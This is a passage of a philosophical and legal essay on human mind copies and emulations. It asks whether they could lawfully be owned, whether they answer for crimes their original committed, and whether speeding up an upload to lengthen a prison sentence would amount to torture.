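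A later treaty, from 1956, covers debt bondage, in which a debtor pledges his own services, or those of someone under his control, as security for a debt. The pledge counts as bondage if the creditor doesn't count the fair value of the work towards the debt, or if nothing limits how long the work lasts and what it involves. If Ana had borrowed the clinic's fee and offered her copy's labour as security, she would have pledged the services of someone under her control. Even with the one-year limit, the arrangement would be debt bondage if the clinic credited the copy's work at a tenth of its value.

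The US Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery and involuntary servitude "within the United States, or any place subject to their jurisdiction", but allows servitude "as a punishment for crime whereof the party shall have been duly convicted". According to Constitution Annotated's *Thirteenth Amendment* (2022), the amendment binds private individuals as well as governments, and it took effect without further legislation. So if the amendment protects the copy, the clinic can't own it, whatever Ana signed.

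A court would first have to decide whether the amendment protects a copy at all. In 2011 the animal-rights group PETA and several individuals sued on behalf of five orcas, claiming that Sea World was holding them as slaves. In *Tilikum et al v. Sea World Parks & Entertainment, Inc. et al* (2012), the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the case because the amendment protects only people. The judge used "humans" and "persons" interchangeably, which didn't matter there because orcas are plainly not human. A physical duplicate of Ana is human, so she should pass this test easily. An emulation might be a person without being human, so its lawyers would have to convince the court that the two words mean different things.

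The judge's reasoning could help either side. He relied on what "slavery" meant in the 1860s and said the amendment could not be read broadly, which would count against an emulation. But he also relied on the words "involuntary" and "punishment for crime" because, he said, only people can serve involuntarily or be convicted of a crime. Ana's copy can refuse to work, and it could follow its own trial. Other courts don't have to follow the decision, and no appeal court has considered a plaintiff like the copy, which could explain the case to its own lawyer.

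A legislature could make copies legal persons, but this might not free them. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) distinguishes instrumental reasons for granting legal personality, such as making someone accountable, from inherent ones, which concern moral worth and autonomy. He finds neither kind sufficient for AI so far. A government might make Ana's copy a legal person for an instrumental reason, so that clients could sue it over mistakes. But companies are legal persons too, and shareholders own them. The law would have to recognise the copy for its own sake to protect it from being owned.

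The copy would also need a court to hear its case. In 1883 the US Supreme Court listed the marks of slavery, including compulsory service, restricted movement and the inability to hold property or bring a case. A judge who refused to hear the copy's case because copies can't sue would therefore be enforcing one of those marks.

Even a court that accepted the copy as a person would have to decide whether its service was involuntary. In a 1988 case, prosecutors accused the operators of a dairy farm of forcing two people with mental disabilities to work, partly by isolating them and keeping them in poor conditions. According to Justia, the Supreme Court ruled that involuntary servitude under the criminal statutes covers only work obtained by using or threatening physical restraint, physical injury or legal coercion. Keeping a copy alone in an egg-shaped device for six months might not meet that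 definition, because the pressure is psychological and an emulation has no body to injure. A prosecutor could answer that a copy with no network connection is as physically confined as a prisoner in a cell. Congress extended the definition to nonviolent coercion in 2000, so this argument would matter less.

A court ruling in the clinic's favour would not show that the clinic had a moral right to the copy. American courts recognised property in people until the Thirteenth Amendment in 1865, but owning people was already wrong before then.

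### Would people enslave copies?

Even a clear law would need public support, and Caplan doubts that copies would get it. In a post on Econlib, he says that most people wouldn't see emulations as human, so the law wouldn't treat them as human either. He thinks evolution gave us sympathy mainly to help humans cooperate, and that we have much less of it for other creatures. In a follow-up, he predicts that we would treat emulations worse than we treat other mammals, and more like characters in a video game. His evidence is how quickly people's attitudes change in *The Twilight Zone* when a character turns out to be a machine.

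The AIMS survey doesn't fit this very well, since Americans reported more concern for exact copies of human brains than for video-game characters. But people can express concern in a survey without giving anything up, and most of the same people thought AIs should be subservient to humans.

Caplan also argues from self-interest. At first, humans would decide whose brain to copy and where the copy woke up. He thinks that, apart from morality and law, the only thing that keeps employers from treating workers as slaves is not knowing how much each worker can do. Cheap tests on copies would tell them, and choosing docile people to copy would make control cheaper still. He doesn't expect owners to treat emulations better later, because doing so would cost more as the number of emulations grew, and docile workers would rarely rebel.

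Hanson answers with the history of slavery. He says that most slaves were war captives, and that slave populations usually shrank unless new wars replenished them. Raising children for their labour took too long to be worth the investment. The American South was unusual because interest rates were low, peace lasted and the law had banned imports. This history offers copies little protection, since nobody has to raise them. Hanson himself admits that copies of a single productive slave could fill a whole sector.

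So Hanson's case depends on which arrangement would make the most money, and he describes four. Under full control, an owner dictates every action and threatens pain, as on a galley or a cotton plantation. Under mixed control, workers manage the details of their work and keep some of what they earn, as skilled slaves often did. Under a debt arrangement, workers choose their own jobs but have to pay off a loan, and under ransom, they or their friends buy their freedom. He thinks full control suits simple work that an overseer can easily measure, but most emulations would have complex jobs, where motivation matters and sabotage is easy for a resentful worker, such as a bookkeeper.

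Some invented figures show why an owner might agree to a ransom. Suppose an enslaved copy produces $100 of work a day and costs $50 to run and $10 to guard, leaving its owner $40. If it were free, it would work more willingly, produce $120 and need no guard, leaving $70 after running costs. It could pay its former owner $50 a day and keep $20, so both would be better off. Hanson therefore expects owners to prefer debts to slaves in most jobs, provided they can rely on the copy to keep paying.

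Caplan thinks Hanson underestimates what slavery is worth to an owner. Free workers can push up their wages by threatening to quit, so he expects a modern slave to earn an owner much more than the same person would as a free employee. Commenters on both men's posts disagreed about this. One had employed a prisoner on work release and found him more productive in the same job once he was free. Another said that if competition pushed a free copy's pay to 0.1% above its running costs, enslaving it would hardly be worth the trouble. On running costs of $1,000, the owner could gain at most $1, so a guard costing $2 would make slavery a loss.

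Peter McCluskey, another commenter, questioned whether owners would know as much as Caplan assumes. If emulations ran more than a thousand times faster than their human owner, they would live through three or four years between his daily checks. McCluskey compared this to the longest sea voyages of past centuries. Emulated overseers could check more often, but the owner would then have to trust the overseers.

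The two also disagree about docility. Hanson found no data on whether American buyers paid more for docile slaves. They did pay more for artisan skills. They also paid more for a guarantee that the slave wouldn't run away, which suggests they cared about something close to docility. Personality research links passivity to neuroticism, which makes people less productive, but also to agreeableness, which may help. Caplan replies that owners used to send rebellious slaves to professional "breakers", and that copying someone compliant would be cheaper.

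Caplan is probably right that some owners would want to enslave copies, and Hanson is probably right that it would pay badly in many jobs. But these are forecasts, and neither gives anyone a right to own a copy. If Caplan is wrong to doubt that emulations would be conscious, his forecast describes an atrocity. Hanson also makes the moral claim that full control is the main thing wrong with slavery, and that the other arrangements aren't strongly objectionable when people choose them freely. But the copy in the invented example chooses to pay $50 a day only because somebody is already holding it captive, so the choice isn't free. Although paying leaves everyone better off, the owner has no more right to the money than a kidnapper has to a ransom.

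### Banning the makers or protecting the copies

The forecasts affect what people should do, even if they don't settle what is permissible. Chomanski explains why with a story about a genie who offers Balthasar a frozen embryo that would otherwise never develop. If Balthasar accepts, the embryo will grow into a person with a good chance of a decent life, but an indestructible device inside them will let him change their mood, intelligence and character, or kill them, at the press of a button. Chomanski thinks Balthasar may accept if everyone in his world always acts justly, and must refuse if everyone enjoys cruelty. In our world, the answer depends on what would stop him from abusing the device. By the same reasoning, the more likely Caplan's forecast is, the stronger the case against making copies, even for someone who means to treat them well.

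Chomanski (2023), in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, argues that the state should not criminalize building artificial servants, even if building them is wrong. He imagines a couple, the McDonalds, who have a son only so that he will work on their farm. They raise him to be obedient, though they would reluctantly let him leave. Chomanski grants that this may be wrong, but argues that a neighbour who locked the McDonalds in her barn for a year as punishment would be going much too far. He thinks a criminal law would go too far in the same way, because the state would also be using force. He sees a possible exception for extremely servile beings, such as a servant who would gladly burn off his legs to make his owner smile, and would let different communities decide where to draw that line.

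The comparison with a neighbour locking someone in her barn makes almost any law look excessive. It would also be outrageous for her to lock up a shopkeeper for selling faulty heaters, yet the state may ban faulty heaters and fine their sellers. Chomanski points out that even a milder penalty depends on force if someone keeps ignoring it, but the same is true of the law on heaters.

Chomanski's argument gives Ana's clinic little protection. He allows that force might be justified against a professor who slips a mind-control pill into a student's water to make her want an academic career. The pill is worse than manipulative advice because it overrides values the student already has. Chomanski says that programmers can't do this to an artificial servant, which has no values until they program some. Ana's scan already has values formed over decades, so a technician who edits it is doing much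 the same as the professor. The copy also can't leave the clinic, unlike the McDonalds' son, who can leave the farm. A state could accept everything Chomanski says about making servants and still prosecute the clinic for holding the copy captive.

Someone would have to find out that the copy was a captive, and Chomanski doubts that a single authority would do this well. The people on licensing boards, inspection teams and ethics committees are as imperfect as the people in the companies they watch. He cites studies that found no effect of child-protection investigations on children's wellbeing. He also doubts that voters would learn enough about emulations to correct a failing regulator.

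Chomanski bases his alternative on a definition of vulnerability. You are extremely vulnerable to someone if you can't flourish without something that only they can supply, and they may withhold it as they please. You become less vulnerable as more people can supply it independently. So he proposes letting emulations who earn money hire protection agencies and switch to a competitor if one serves them badly. Emulations might also choose their citizenship, so that countries would compete to protect them in return for taxes. Agencies would have a reason to look for mistreated emulations, who are potential customers, and might find hidden ones by monitoring energy use.

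Competition helps only customers who can leave. Ana's copy has no wages to pay an agency and no way to contact one, and the clinic could pay an agency more to ignore the copy than the copy could pay to be rescued. Competition between countries could also make things worse. Until copies can move themselves, their owners decide where they run, and countries may attract those owners by promising not to inspect. The weak record of child protection doesn't show that hired agencies would do better, since nobody has tried them on emulations. Chomanski himself calls the proposal schematic.

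Some of these gaps can be filled before the copy wakes. Chomanski suggests that if emulation preserves identity, people could hire an agency before the scan. Ana could do this even if the copy will be a different person, just as parents can insure a child who isn't born yet. But some public authority would still have to guarantee every copy a way to contact the outside world and a right to move to another host, and punish hosts who deny either. Competing hosts and agencies could then fill many of the remaining gaps.

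The clinic has power over Ana's copy largely because it fills several roles at once. It made the copy, runs the computer, keeps the backups and collects the fees. If the copy rented computing time from one company, kept its backups with another and did bookkeeping for a third, an employer unhappy with the ledgers could fire it but couldn't switch it off.

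## Does the copy answer for what the original did?

Once copies can hold jobs and rent their own computers, the police may want to arrest one. Suppose Ana, a bookkeeper, stole from a client in January, and detectives learn in April that a copy of her, also working as a bookkeeper, remembers the theft. The copy knows which account the money went to and remembers thinking that the client would never notice. But Ana took the money weeks before anyone started the copy, so if the detectives arrest it, they seem to be accusing it of something that happened before it existed.

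### Locke's test

Locke would have asked whether the copy is conscious of the theft as its own act. He thought a person answers for a past act because she is the same person who did it, and that she is the same person because her consciousness extends back to it. His best-known example, quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *Locke’s psychological theory of personal identity*, is a prince whose soul carries his memories into the body of a cobbler. Locke says everyone can see that the person who wakes up is the prince, "accountable only for the Prince's actions". On this view, if the cobbler stole some leather before the switch, it would be unjust to punish the prince for it.

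Locke made this link between memory and justice part of his idea of a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity*, he thought of persons as beings who can answer for their actions and who plan ahead with punishment and reward in mind. If a judge punishes me for the acts of a self whose experiences I can't remember, Locke asks, "what difference is there between that punishment, and being created miserable?" According to the same entry, he expected the sentences on the Day of Judgment to be just because everyone would be conscious of having done what they were suffering for.

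The copy remembers the theft as vividly as Ana does, so it seems to pass Locke's test. But unlike the prince in Locke's example, Ana is still in her original body, so two people now have the consciousness that is supposed to identify a single culprit.

Memory is also an unreliable guide by itself. If the clinic erased Ana's memories of January, she would no longer be accountable on Locke's test, though she would still have the money. Loque (2022), in *John Locke e a Identidade Pessoal*, describes the impasse when a defendant says he has no consciousness of the crime. The court can't tell whether punishing him is just if it can't establish that he is the person who committed it. Someone who never stole anything could also be given a memory of the theft. *John Locke on Personal Identity* interprets Locke as making consciousness of an act necessary but not sufficient for punishment, which leaves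 room to acquit that person.

Pummer (2014), in *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, suggests that the memory must also come from the crime. He imagines a device that gives an innocent woman a false memory of murder, exactly like the murderer's own. He thinks she deserves no punishment, because her memory comes from the device and not from a murder. Ana's copy remembers a theft because Ana committed one and the scanner recorded the traces it left in her brain. This connects the copy to the crime much better than a false memory would, but whether it is enough for the copy to deserve punishment depends on whether desert can pass from one person to another.

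### One killer and two successors

Pummer argues that it can, using a man who murders an old woman for cutting in front of him at the grocery store. A week later the man has sincerely repented and is volunteering at a soup kitchen, and punishing him would benefit nobody. Many people think he deserves punishment anyway. Then a drunk driver destroys his body, and surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a new one. The two patients, Lefty and Righty, wake up in separate cottages, both remembering the murder and both sorry for it. If the murder deserves twenty years, the argument runs like this:

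1. The killer deserves twenty years, even though he has reformed.
2. If only the left half of his brain had survived, Lefty would deserve twenty years. If only the right half had survived, Righty would.
3. Whether somebody else merely exists can't change how much punishment a person deserves.
4. So when both halves survive, Lefty and Righty deserve twenty years each, or forty in total.

The conclusion conflicts with another belief that most people would accept, that dividing a person can't by itself increase the total punishment deserved.

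The first premise states a strong form of retributivism, the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer whether or not any good comes of it. Someone who thinks punishment is justified only by its benefits will reject this premise, so the puzzle doesn't arise for them.

The second premise is plausible for brain halves, because a man who loses half his brain and carries on much as before is still the same man. It is more doubtful for scans, because Lockeans and bodily theorists disagree about whether the copy would have been Ana if she had died in the scanner. Pummer's argument applies to the copy only on theories where the copy would have been Ana. On those theories, the third premise means that Ana's survival can't reduce the copy's guilt.

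Opponents of the third premise can say that only the person who did something can deserve punishment for it. If neither Lefty nor Righty is the killer, because they can't both be, then neither deserves punishment. Pummer replies that Lefty is the killer's continuer, meaning that he would have been the killer if Righty hadn't survived. Only "a technicality involving the logic of identity" prevents Lefty from being the killer, and we don't believe a murderer can escape punishment on such a technicality.

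Others might divide the sentence and give each man ten years. Pummer objects that Lefty can't deserve ten years less just because surgeons happened to save somebody else. Luck can change how much people suffer without changing how much they deserve to. Satan, for example, would deserve no less punishment if he found a bunker where nobody could reach him. Debts may work differently, since a lender can forgive a loan and a stranger can pay it off. Pummer therefore thinks the successors of someone who owes money might reasonably each owe a share.

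If we accept the conclusion, it applies again each time someone divides. After ten rounds there are 1,024 people, who together deserve 20,480 years for one murder, though nobody has done any further wrong or become a worse person. Pummer thinks a retributivist could defensibly accept this. The total sounds worse than it is, since no one serves more than the killer would have. But the retributivist has to say that 1,024 repentant people ought to suffer for one death even if it does nobody any good. Anyone appalled by that has a reason to doubt the first premise.

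### A million people who become one

Pummer finds a harder problem when people fuse, as copies might if someone could merge their files. In one example, Angela deserves twenty years for a planned murder and Barbara deserves fifteen for an impulsive one. They have nearly identical minds and merge into one person, Carol. Both of them in effect suffer whatever Carol suffers, so giving her the combined thirty-five years would punish each of them far too much. A court might give Carol the average, 17.5 years, or a little less if it thinks overpunishing is worse than underpunishing. But if a million murderers who each deserved twenty years had merged with Barbara, 17.5 years would seem too lenient, and the average would be almost exactly twenty.

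Suppose that Angela first divides into a million people, who seconds later all merge with Barbara into one person, Dorothy. If each of the million deserves twenty years, then Dorothy deserves almost twenty, about two and a half years more than Carol. But Dorothy and Carol would be punished for the same two murders. Pummer also imagines the million merging back into one person, who then merges with Barbara. The person they first merge into should deserve what Angela deserved, and it hardly matters whether Barbara joins during that merger or just after it. So Dorothy should deserve no more than Carol.

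Pummer concludes that we must reject one of three claims: that Dorothy deserves no more than Carol, that numbers matter when people merge, and that division multiplies desert. Rejecting the third would also mean rejecting either his first premise about the killer or the principle that other people's existence is irrelevant. He finds every option implausible and takes this as some reason to rethink whether wrongdoers deserve punishment at all in the sense he describes.

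Curtis, in *There's No Need to Rethink Desert*, replies that people deserve punishment for particular acts, rather than simply deserving twenty years, and that we need to keep track of which acts. A person formed from a million separate murderers and Barbara would answer for 1,000,001 murders. Dorothy answers for two, just as Carol does, so they deserve the same sentence. Merging can therefore affect what someone deserves, but only by changing the number of crimes they answer for.

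Curtis admits that this can seem wrong just before the merger, when a million people each deserve twenty years and it may seem irrelevant whether they were all one person a few seconds ago. He thinks this intuition comes from living in a world where people don't divide, so those who deserve punishment have always committed their own separate crimes. That explanation is reasonable, and courts already keep track of crimes.

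His reply solves the puzzle about fusion but does not change the original result. He agrees with Pummer that each person who comes from a division deserves the full punishment for the earlier act. Lefty and Righty therefore still deserve twenty years each, and he has no objection to the 20,480. He also has to accept that, in the few seconds before they merge, the million people who come from Angela deserve twenty million years between them. His reply does not help with copies that never merge, like Ana's.

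### Escaping by copying yourself

An offender might welcome the opposite view, that a successor deserves no punishment unless it is identical to the person who committed the crime. Walker (2020), in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature*, argues that any theory of identity that doesn't allow people to branch is deeply problematic, especially for criminal punishment. If a person stops existing when she branches, and only the person who committed a crime may be punished for it, a thief could have herself copied before her trial. The judge would then have to release both of the resulting women, even though both would remember the theft. Pummer quotes the philosopher David Wiggins, who describes this as a way to "evade responsibility by contriving" one's own fission.

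*You & Yours* (Cushing, 2020) turns the same reasoning into a comic fable about money. A rich man named Horace Dent plays with the controls of an alien spacecraft until there are two of him. His brother, who stands to inherit, tells them both that Horace no longer exists, because neither has a better claim to be him than the other. In court, the brother's lawyer offers each of them $50,000 a year in Horace's memory. One of the two asks why a double success should count as a failure. If the court accepted the brother's argument, it would also cancel Horace's debts and close any case against him.

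Under the best-candidate version of the no-branching rule, Ana would still be responsible for what she did, because she still has her old brain. But if a thief used a scanner that destroyed her brain and had two emulations started at the same moment, neither emulation would be responsible for the theft, because neither would be the better candidate for being her.

Walker's remedy is to allow branching by distinguishing types from tokens. Both emulations would be tokens of the type that committed the theft. In the forum thread *Personal Identity and Uploading, by Mark Walker*, a reader of his earlier paper objected that types are abstract, so it would be surprising to learn that you are one. A court can lock up only tokens, and resembling the thief isn't enough to make a token guilty. A woman exactly like Ana who came into existence by chance on another planet, with the same apparent memory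 of stealing, would be innocent. To be guilty, a token would also have to descend from the person who committed the theft.

Mertsalov (2023), in *In defence of the standard psychological theory*, argues that Walker's approach is untenable and that the standard theory can already handle these cases. It can do so in at least two ways without allowing that a person can branch. Pummer keeps the rule about identity but lets a continuer deserve punishment for somebody else's act. *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) argues that even if nobody is the same agent from one time to another, people can still be complicit in, criticisable for or liable for what they did earlier, much as they can be for what others do. The thief with two emulations escapes only if the court holds both that branching ends a person and that nobody else can answer for what she did.

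Copying without branching is a less convincing reason to excuse the copy. Conscious Entities (2015), a blog, describes a criminal robot, Crimbot 1, whose captors download its software, wipe its body and load the software into another. If this destroyed the guilty robot and created an innocent one, any criminal machine could be reformed by reloading its software, an idea Crimbot 1 ridicules. Loading the software back into the original body would be like switching the robot off for a minute. But the blog also raises the question of whether a hundred copies would all deserve punishment for what one robot did.

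Noonan asks what would happen to the law if people often divided and could do so at will. We ordinarily think that only the person who did something deserves punishment or reward for it. Suppose that dividing ends a person, and that people don't fundamentally mind this as long as their successors do well. Punishing only the original offender would then be pointless, because she could avoid prison by dividing. Promised rewards would also motivate people less, since many would divide before receiving them. On this account, our ordinary principle is only a rule of thumb that works because nobody divides.

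Noonan would keep the principle that nobody should be punished for someone else's act, and he thinks Lewis's view of fission allows this. If the two people who emerge from a division were both there all along, both committed the crime, and a court can punish both. Dividing would not let a criminal escape punishment, because on this view nobody ceases to exist.

But this makes the number of criminals depend on what happens after the crime. Briggs and Nolan's *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* describes six people sharing a pie. One of them is due to divide into a hundred people next week, and he demands the whole pie because, he says, a hundred people are already sitting in his chair. If we add up everyone's enjoyment, he should get it. Prison would raise the same problem. If Ana were due to become four people, a judge who imprisoned her in February would be locking up four thieves at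 once. Each day inside would count as four days of suffering, which might seem like a reason to release her early, even though there was only one woman in the cell.

### Five years or twenty

Suppose the theft carries a five-year sentence and the clinic made three copies of Ana from the March scan, so four women now remember taking the money. If we count years as each woman experiences them, and ignore the possibility of running a copy at high speed to shorten her sentence, a court could choose among three rules.

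| Who serves the sentence | Ana | Each copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original alone | 5 years | None | 5 years |
| All four, in full | 5 years | 5 years | 20 years |
| All four, sharing it | 1.25 years | 1.25 years | 5 years |

Desert supports the first or second rule, depending on what a copy inherits. If only the woman who took the money can deserve prison, Ana serves five years and the copies go free. If a continuer inherits everything the original deserved, and a scan is enough to make someone a continuer, each of the four women serves five years, for a total of twenty. Sharing the sentence is hard to defend as desert, since it would cut Ana's time by three years and nine months just because a clinic ran copies of her. Sharing makes more sense for the stolen money. If Ana took $8,000, the client is owed $8,000 however many women remember taking it. The money is presumably still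 in Ana's account, so she should pay first.

How well each rule deters a thief depends on whom she cares about. If she cares only about the woman who will walk home from the clinic, she expects five years under either of the first two rules, and fifteen months if the sentence is shared. Giving the three copies full sentences as well adds fifteen years of misery without deterring her any more. If she cares equally about all four, she expects an average of fifteen months each under both the first and the third rule. With ninety-nine copies instead of three, the average would fall to about eighteen days. Only full sentences for everyone would stop this thief from lowering the average by ordering more copies.

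Less drastic measures could stop Ana without anyone imprisoning a copy. Courts already take away the passports of suspects who might run, and they could forbid suspects to use a scanner. A legislature could also make it a separate offence to have oneself copied to avoid a sentence. A threat of long sentences for copies can't deter someone who doesn't know about it, and in January Ana may not yet have thought of being copied.

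The case for protecting the public depends on what the four women are likely to do next. All of them have the character that led Ana to steal, and if they are working as bookkeepers, they all have the opportunity. Suppose each has a 10% chance of stealing again. The expected number who steal rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and if their choices are independent, the chance of at least one theft rises from 10% to about 34%. So copying an offender can make the public less safe without making anybody guiltier. That risk justifies having someone check the books or keeping all four away from clients' accounts, but hardly five years in prison, and a copy with no access to money needs no restriction.

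Reform can't be shared out among the four women either. Sending Ana on a course on honesty teaches the copies nothing, though a course that works for her will probably work for them. They may also need different things. By April, a copy running at ten times normal speed has had a year to regret the theft, while Ana has had five weeks since the scan. One copy may have written to the client to confess, while another may have started to think the theft was clever. A court that wants to reform people should interview all four before it decides anything.

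All of these aims support holding Ana responsible for the theft, though perhaps not sending her to prison for five years. The copies can reasonably accept having their work supervised and losing any share of the stolen money. The only strong argument for imprisoning them as well is that they deserve it. That argument assumes that continuers inherit what the original person deserved and that a copy made from a scan is a continuer, and both claims are disputed.

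A court that isn't sure about these claims could apply the jurist William Blackstone's principle, which Pummer quotes, that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this means a court should punish someone only if it is more than 91% sure she is guilty. Blackstone was thinking of doubts about facts, but a copy that doesn't deserve prison suffers just as much whether the court's mistake was factual or philosophical. Since specialists disagree about whether an emulation would even continue the life of someone who had died, it is hard to see how a judge could be 91% sure Ana's copies deserve prison.

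This caution would leave some crimes unpunished. If the thief destroyed her own brain and left two emulations behind, they would get the same benefit of the doubt, and there would be no original to punish instead. A society that took this approach would have to take more care to keep suspects away from scanners.

### What people say about inherited obligations

Psychologists have tested how people assign debts and punishments when a person's mind and body are separated. *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?* (Protzko, Tobia and colleagues, 2023) used brain swaps, similar to Locke's story of the prince and the cobbler. In one experiment, two women are dying after a car crash, and surgeons put each woman's brain into the other's body. One woman, Jane, owed $2,000 before the crash as a loan, a promised gift to charity or a tax penalty. The researchers asked 300 Americans whose bank account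 the money should come from.

Of the 257 people who thought that anyone should pay, 50% took the whole payment from the account that went with Jane's body, which now had the other woman's brain. Another 21% took it all from the account that went with her mind, and the rest took some from each. The kind of debt made no clear difference.

A larger experiment asked 1,500 American adults about John, a tax cheat who receives a $2,000 fine and twenty months in prison and then exchanges brains with a man named Adam. The figures below cover the participants who correctly said that John's memories would go with his brain.

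| Obligation | All to the man with John's mind | All to the man with John's body |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the fine | 35% | 26% |
| Serve the prison sentence | 41% | 11% |

So participants were less willing to base a prison sentence than a fine on which body a man woke up in. This roughly fits Pummer's suggestion that desert is tied more strictly to the person than debt is. But many divided the sentence between the two men, which means giving some months in prison to a man with no memory of cheating on his taxes, a punishment Locke would have considered no different from creating him miserable.

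Experts didn't agree with Locke either. Protzko and colleagues compared 679 members of the public with 576 lawyers, accountants and bank managers, whose work involves keeping track of obligations. The professionals were more likely to say that the fine followed the body, and more likely to say the same of a contract to work forty hours a week that John had signed before the swap. Asked where John was, 40% of the professionals put him wholly with his old body, compared with 32% of the public. The researchers suggest that people in these jobs may prefer a test they can enforce, since a body is easier to identify than a mind.

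Another of their experiments suggests that a copy would still be responsible for what the original did even if its character changed. They told 289 people about a woman who lost either part of her memory or her whole moral conscience after brain surgery. Participants were much more inclined to see her as a different person if she had lost her conscience. But 87% said she still had to repay a bank loan and 92% said the same of a speeding ticket, and it made no difference which faculty she had lost. More than a third of the participants failed an attention check, though excluding them doesn't seem to change the results much.

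None of the people in these stories share the same mind. Ana has both her old body and her old mind, so people who assign responsibility by either one would probably hold her responsible. Those who assign it by mind might also blame the copy, but the experiments didn't test this. The experiments don't support letting Ana off because she has been copied, and they provide very little support for imprisoning her copies.

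### When the theft happened

The case is easier if the theft came after the scan, because the copy neither remembers it nor took part in it. Pummer notes that although Lefty and Righty may both answer for what the killer did, neither is a continuation of the other. If Lefty commits a new crime, Righty doesn't deserve punishment for it.

| When and by whom | Ana | The copy |
|---|---|---|
| By Ana in January, before the scan | Guilty | Guilty only if a copy inherits what its original deserves |
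| By Ana in mid-March | Guilty | Innocent, unless it helped her |
| By the copy in mid-March | Innocent, unless she ordered it or helped | Guilty, unless somebody forced it |
| Planned by Ana in February, carried out by the copy in March | Answers for the plan and for any part she played in carrying it out | Guilty, unless somebody forced it |

In the second case, the detectives would have to be careful with evidence. Ana's copy has her passwords, her handwriting and her way of hiding things in a spreadsheet, so almost any evidence that implicates one woman also implicates the other. The copy may also be the best available witness on how Ana would have done it, but knowing how she thinks doesn't mean the copy helped her.

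The exception for force matters in the third case. If the clinic threatens to delete the copy unless it moves a client's money, the copy has the same excuse as a cashier who empties the till at gunpoint. If the copy steals freely, for instance to buy hardware it needs to escape, it is guilty, but a court might be lenient because the clinic was holding it captive. Ana isn't guilty of a theft she knew nothing about, but she may owe the client compensation if the copy was working for her, as employers sometimes do when their staff steal.

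The fourth case resembles one of Pummer's, in which a man who knows he is about to divide decides that one of the resulting people, Lefty, will rob a bank and the other, Righty, will send a cheque to a malaria charity. Both then do as he intended. Pummer thinks that if Righty deserves punishment, it is because he continues the life of someone who formed a wicked intention. Righty may seem to share the blame for the robbery, but the robbery is only evidence of that intention, so he would deserve just as much punishment if Lefty had lost his nerve. Righty might deserve more if he knew what Lefty was about to do and didn't warn anybody.

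On this reasoning, what Ana deserves for planning the theft in February doesn't depend on whether the copy goes through with it. But if she ordered the copy because it would wake up intending to steal, she did more than plan the theft. She arranged it, just as she would have by hiring a burglar. Prosecutors would have trouble charging her with conspiracy, because conspiracy takes an agreement between at least two people and only one woman was making plans in February. On Lewis's view there were two, but neither could yet tell herself apart from the other, so they could hardly have made an agreement.

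A copy can deserve punishment for the theft only if the scan was made after it. Suppose the clinic had also scanned Ana in December, before she stole anything, and started a copy from that scan in March. This copy would closely resemble the others, and an auditor might want to watch it. But it wouldn't continue the life of anyone who had stolen the money, so it wouldn't deserve punishment for the theft. It might have done the same in January, but a court that punished it for that would be punishing it for its character.

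An emulation could try to exploit this by restoring itself from a backup. Suppose an emulated bookkeeper saves a backup on Monday, steals a client's money on Tuesday, and arranges for the backup to replace her that night. The bookkeeper who wakes on Wednesday has never stolen anything, and under Locke's test she would not be responsible for the theft. But if she planned the scheme before Monday's backup, she remembers the plan and knows where to look for the money. She answers for the plan, and if she collects the money, she commits a new offence.

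If the bookkeeper stole the money on impulse and then erased her Tuesday in a panic, the person who wakes on Wednesday has done nothing wrong. The court can make her return the money, but the only person who deserved punishment for the theft is gone.

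## May a copy be used to carry out or threaten a punishment?

So far the courts have dealt with copies that somebody else made. A state with its own scanners could also make them. It could start a copy of Ana to imprison it in her place, to frighten her with what might happen to it, or to question it about the missing money.

### A thousand years in nine hours

*Enhanced punishment* (Roache, 2013) describes a way to lengthen a prison sentence by uploading the prisoner. Rebecca Roache, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote the blog post on the day Daniel Pelka's mother and stepfather received life sentences for his murder. They had starved and beaten the four-year-old, and would serve at least thirty years, which Roache called "laughably inadequate". She suggested that a computer might one day run an uploaded offender a million times faster than a brain. At that speed, a thousand-year sentence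 would take 8 hours and 46 minutes, and a few more hours would allow for centuries of rehabilitation.

The officer in "White Christmas" runs Joe's copy so fast that it lives through 1.44 million years in a day. At Roache's speed, which is about 526 times slower, that would take about seventeen months.

Many readers thought Roache was recommending such sentences. She clarified the following March, in *The future of punishment*, that she endorsed none of them and wanted people to assess these technologies before anyone developed them. She was interested in a problem for retributivists, who think a punishment should be proportional to the crime. Roache explains in *More cyborg justice* that nobody would choose Daniel's fate over his murderers' thirty years, so their punishment seems too light for their crime. If technology could make a sentence harsher without making it inhumane, a pure retributivist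 would seem committed to using it, though Roache isn't one herself.

Luke Davies replied in Practical Ethics' *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment* that these sentences would be psychological torture and that the law should prohibit them. If only the prisoner's mind speeds up, nothing outside can keep pace, and the prisoner is alone with their thoughts. Davies expects a thousand years of simulated labour to cause severe psychological damage too, though no physical injury. He admits that he has no principle for distinguishing torture from severe but fair punishment. Sandberg commented that people adapt to long sentences better than we tend to think, but he also saw no good reason to add suffering.

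We can reject the thousand-year sentence without such a principle. David Wallace, commenting on Roache's original post, pointed out that whips, racks and starvation diets could already make prison far worse. Britain refuses to use them, even on people who have tortured others, because it holds that the state should never inflict that much suffering. It has therefore given up trying to match a criminal's suffering to the victim's, and being able to run a mind on a faster computer is no reason to resume.

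### Does a faster sentence hurt more?

Wallace's argument applies only if the prisoner really suffers for about a thousand years, not nine hours. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether an upload sentenced to four years should serve four years of clock time or of subjective time. They propose, without argument, that when the duration of an experience matters in itself, we should count its subjective duration.

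They distinguish running faster from misjudging the time. In an interview excerpted by Gizmodo, Roache imagined a pill that made a prisoner feel as if he were serving a thousand years. He might simply be wrong about how long he had been inside, whereas an upload running a million times faster would have a thousand years' worth of thoughts. For a five-year sentence like the one Ana's theft carries, the choice of clock makes an enormous difference:

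| Speed of the copy | Clock time needed for five subjective years | Subjective time in five clock years |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 years | 5 years |
| 10 times normal | 6 months | 50 years |
| 1 million times normal | 2.6 minutes | 5 million years |
| 526 million times normal, as in "White Christmas" | 0.3 seconds | 2.6 billion years |

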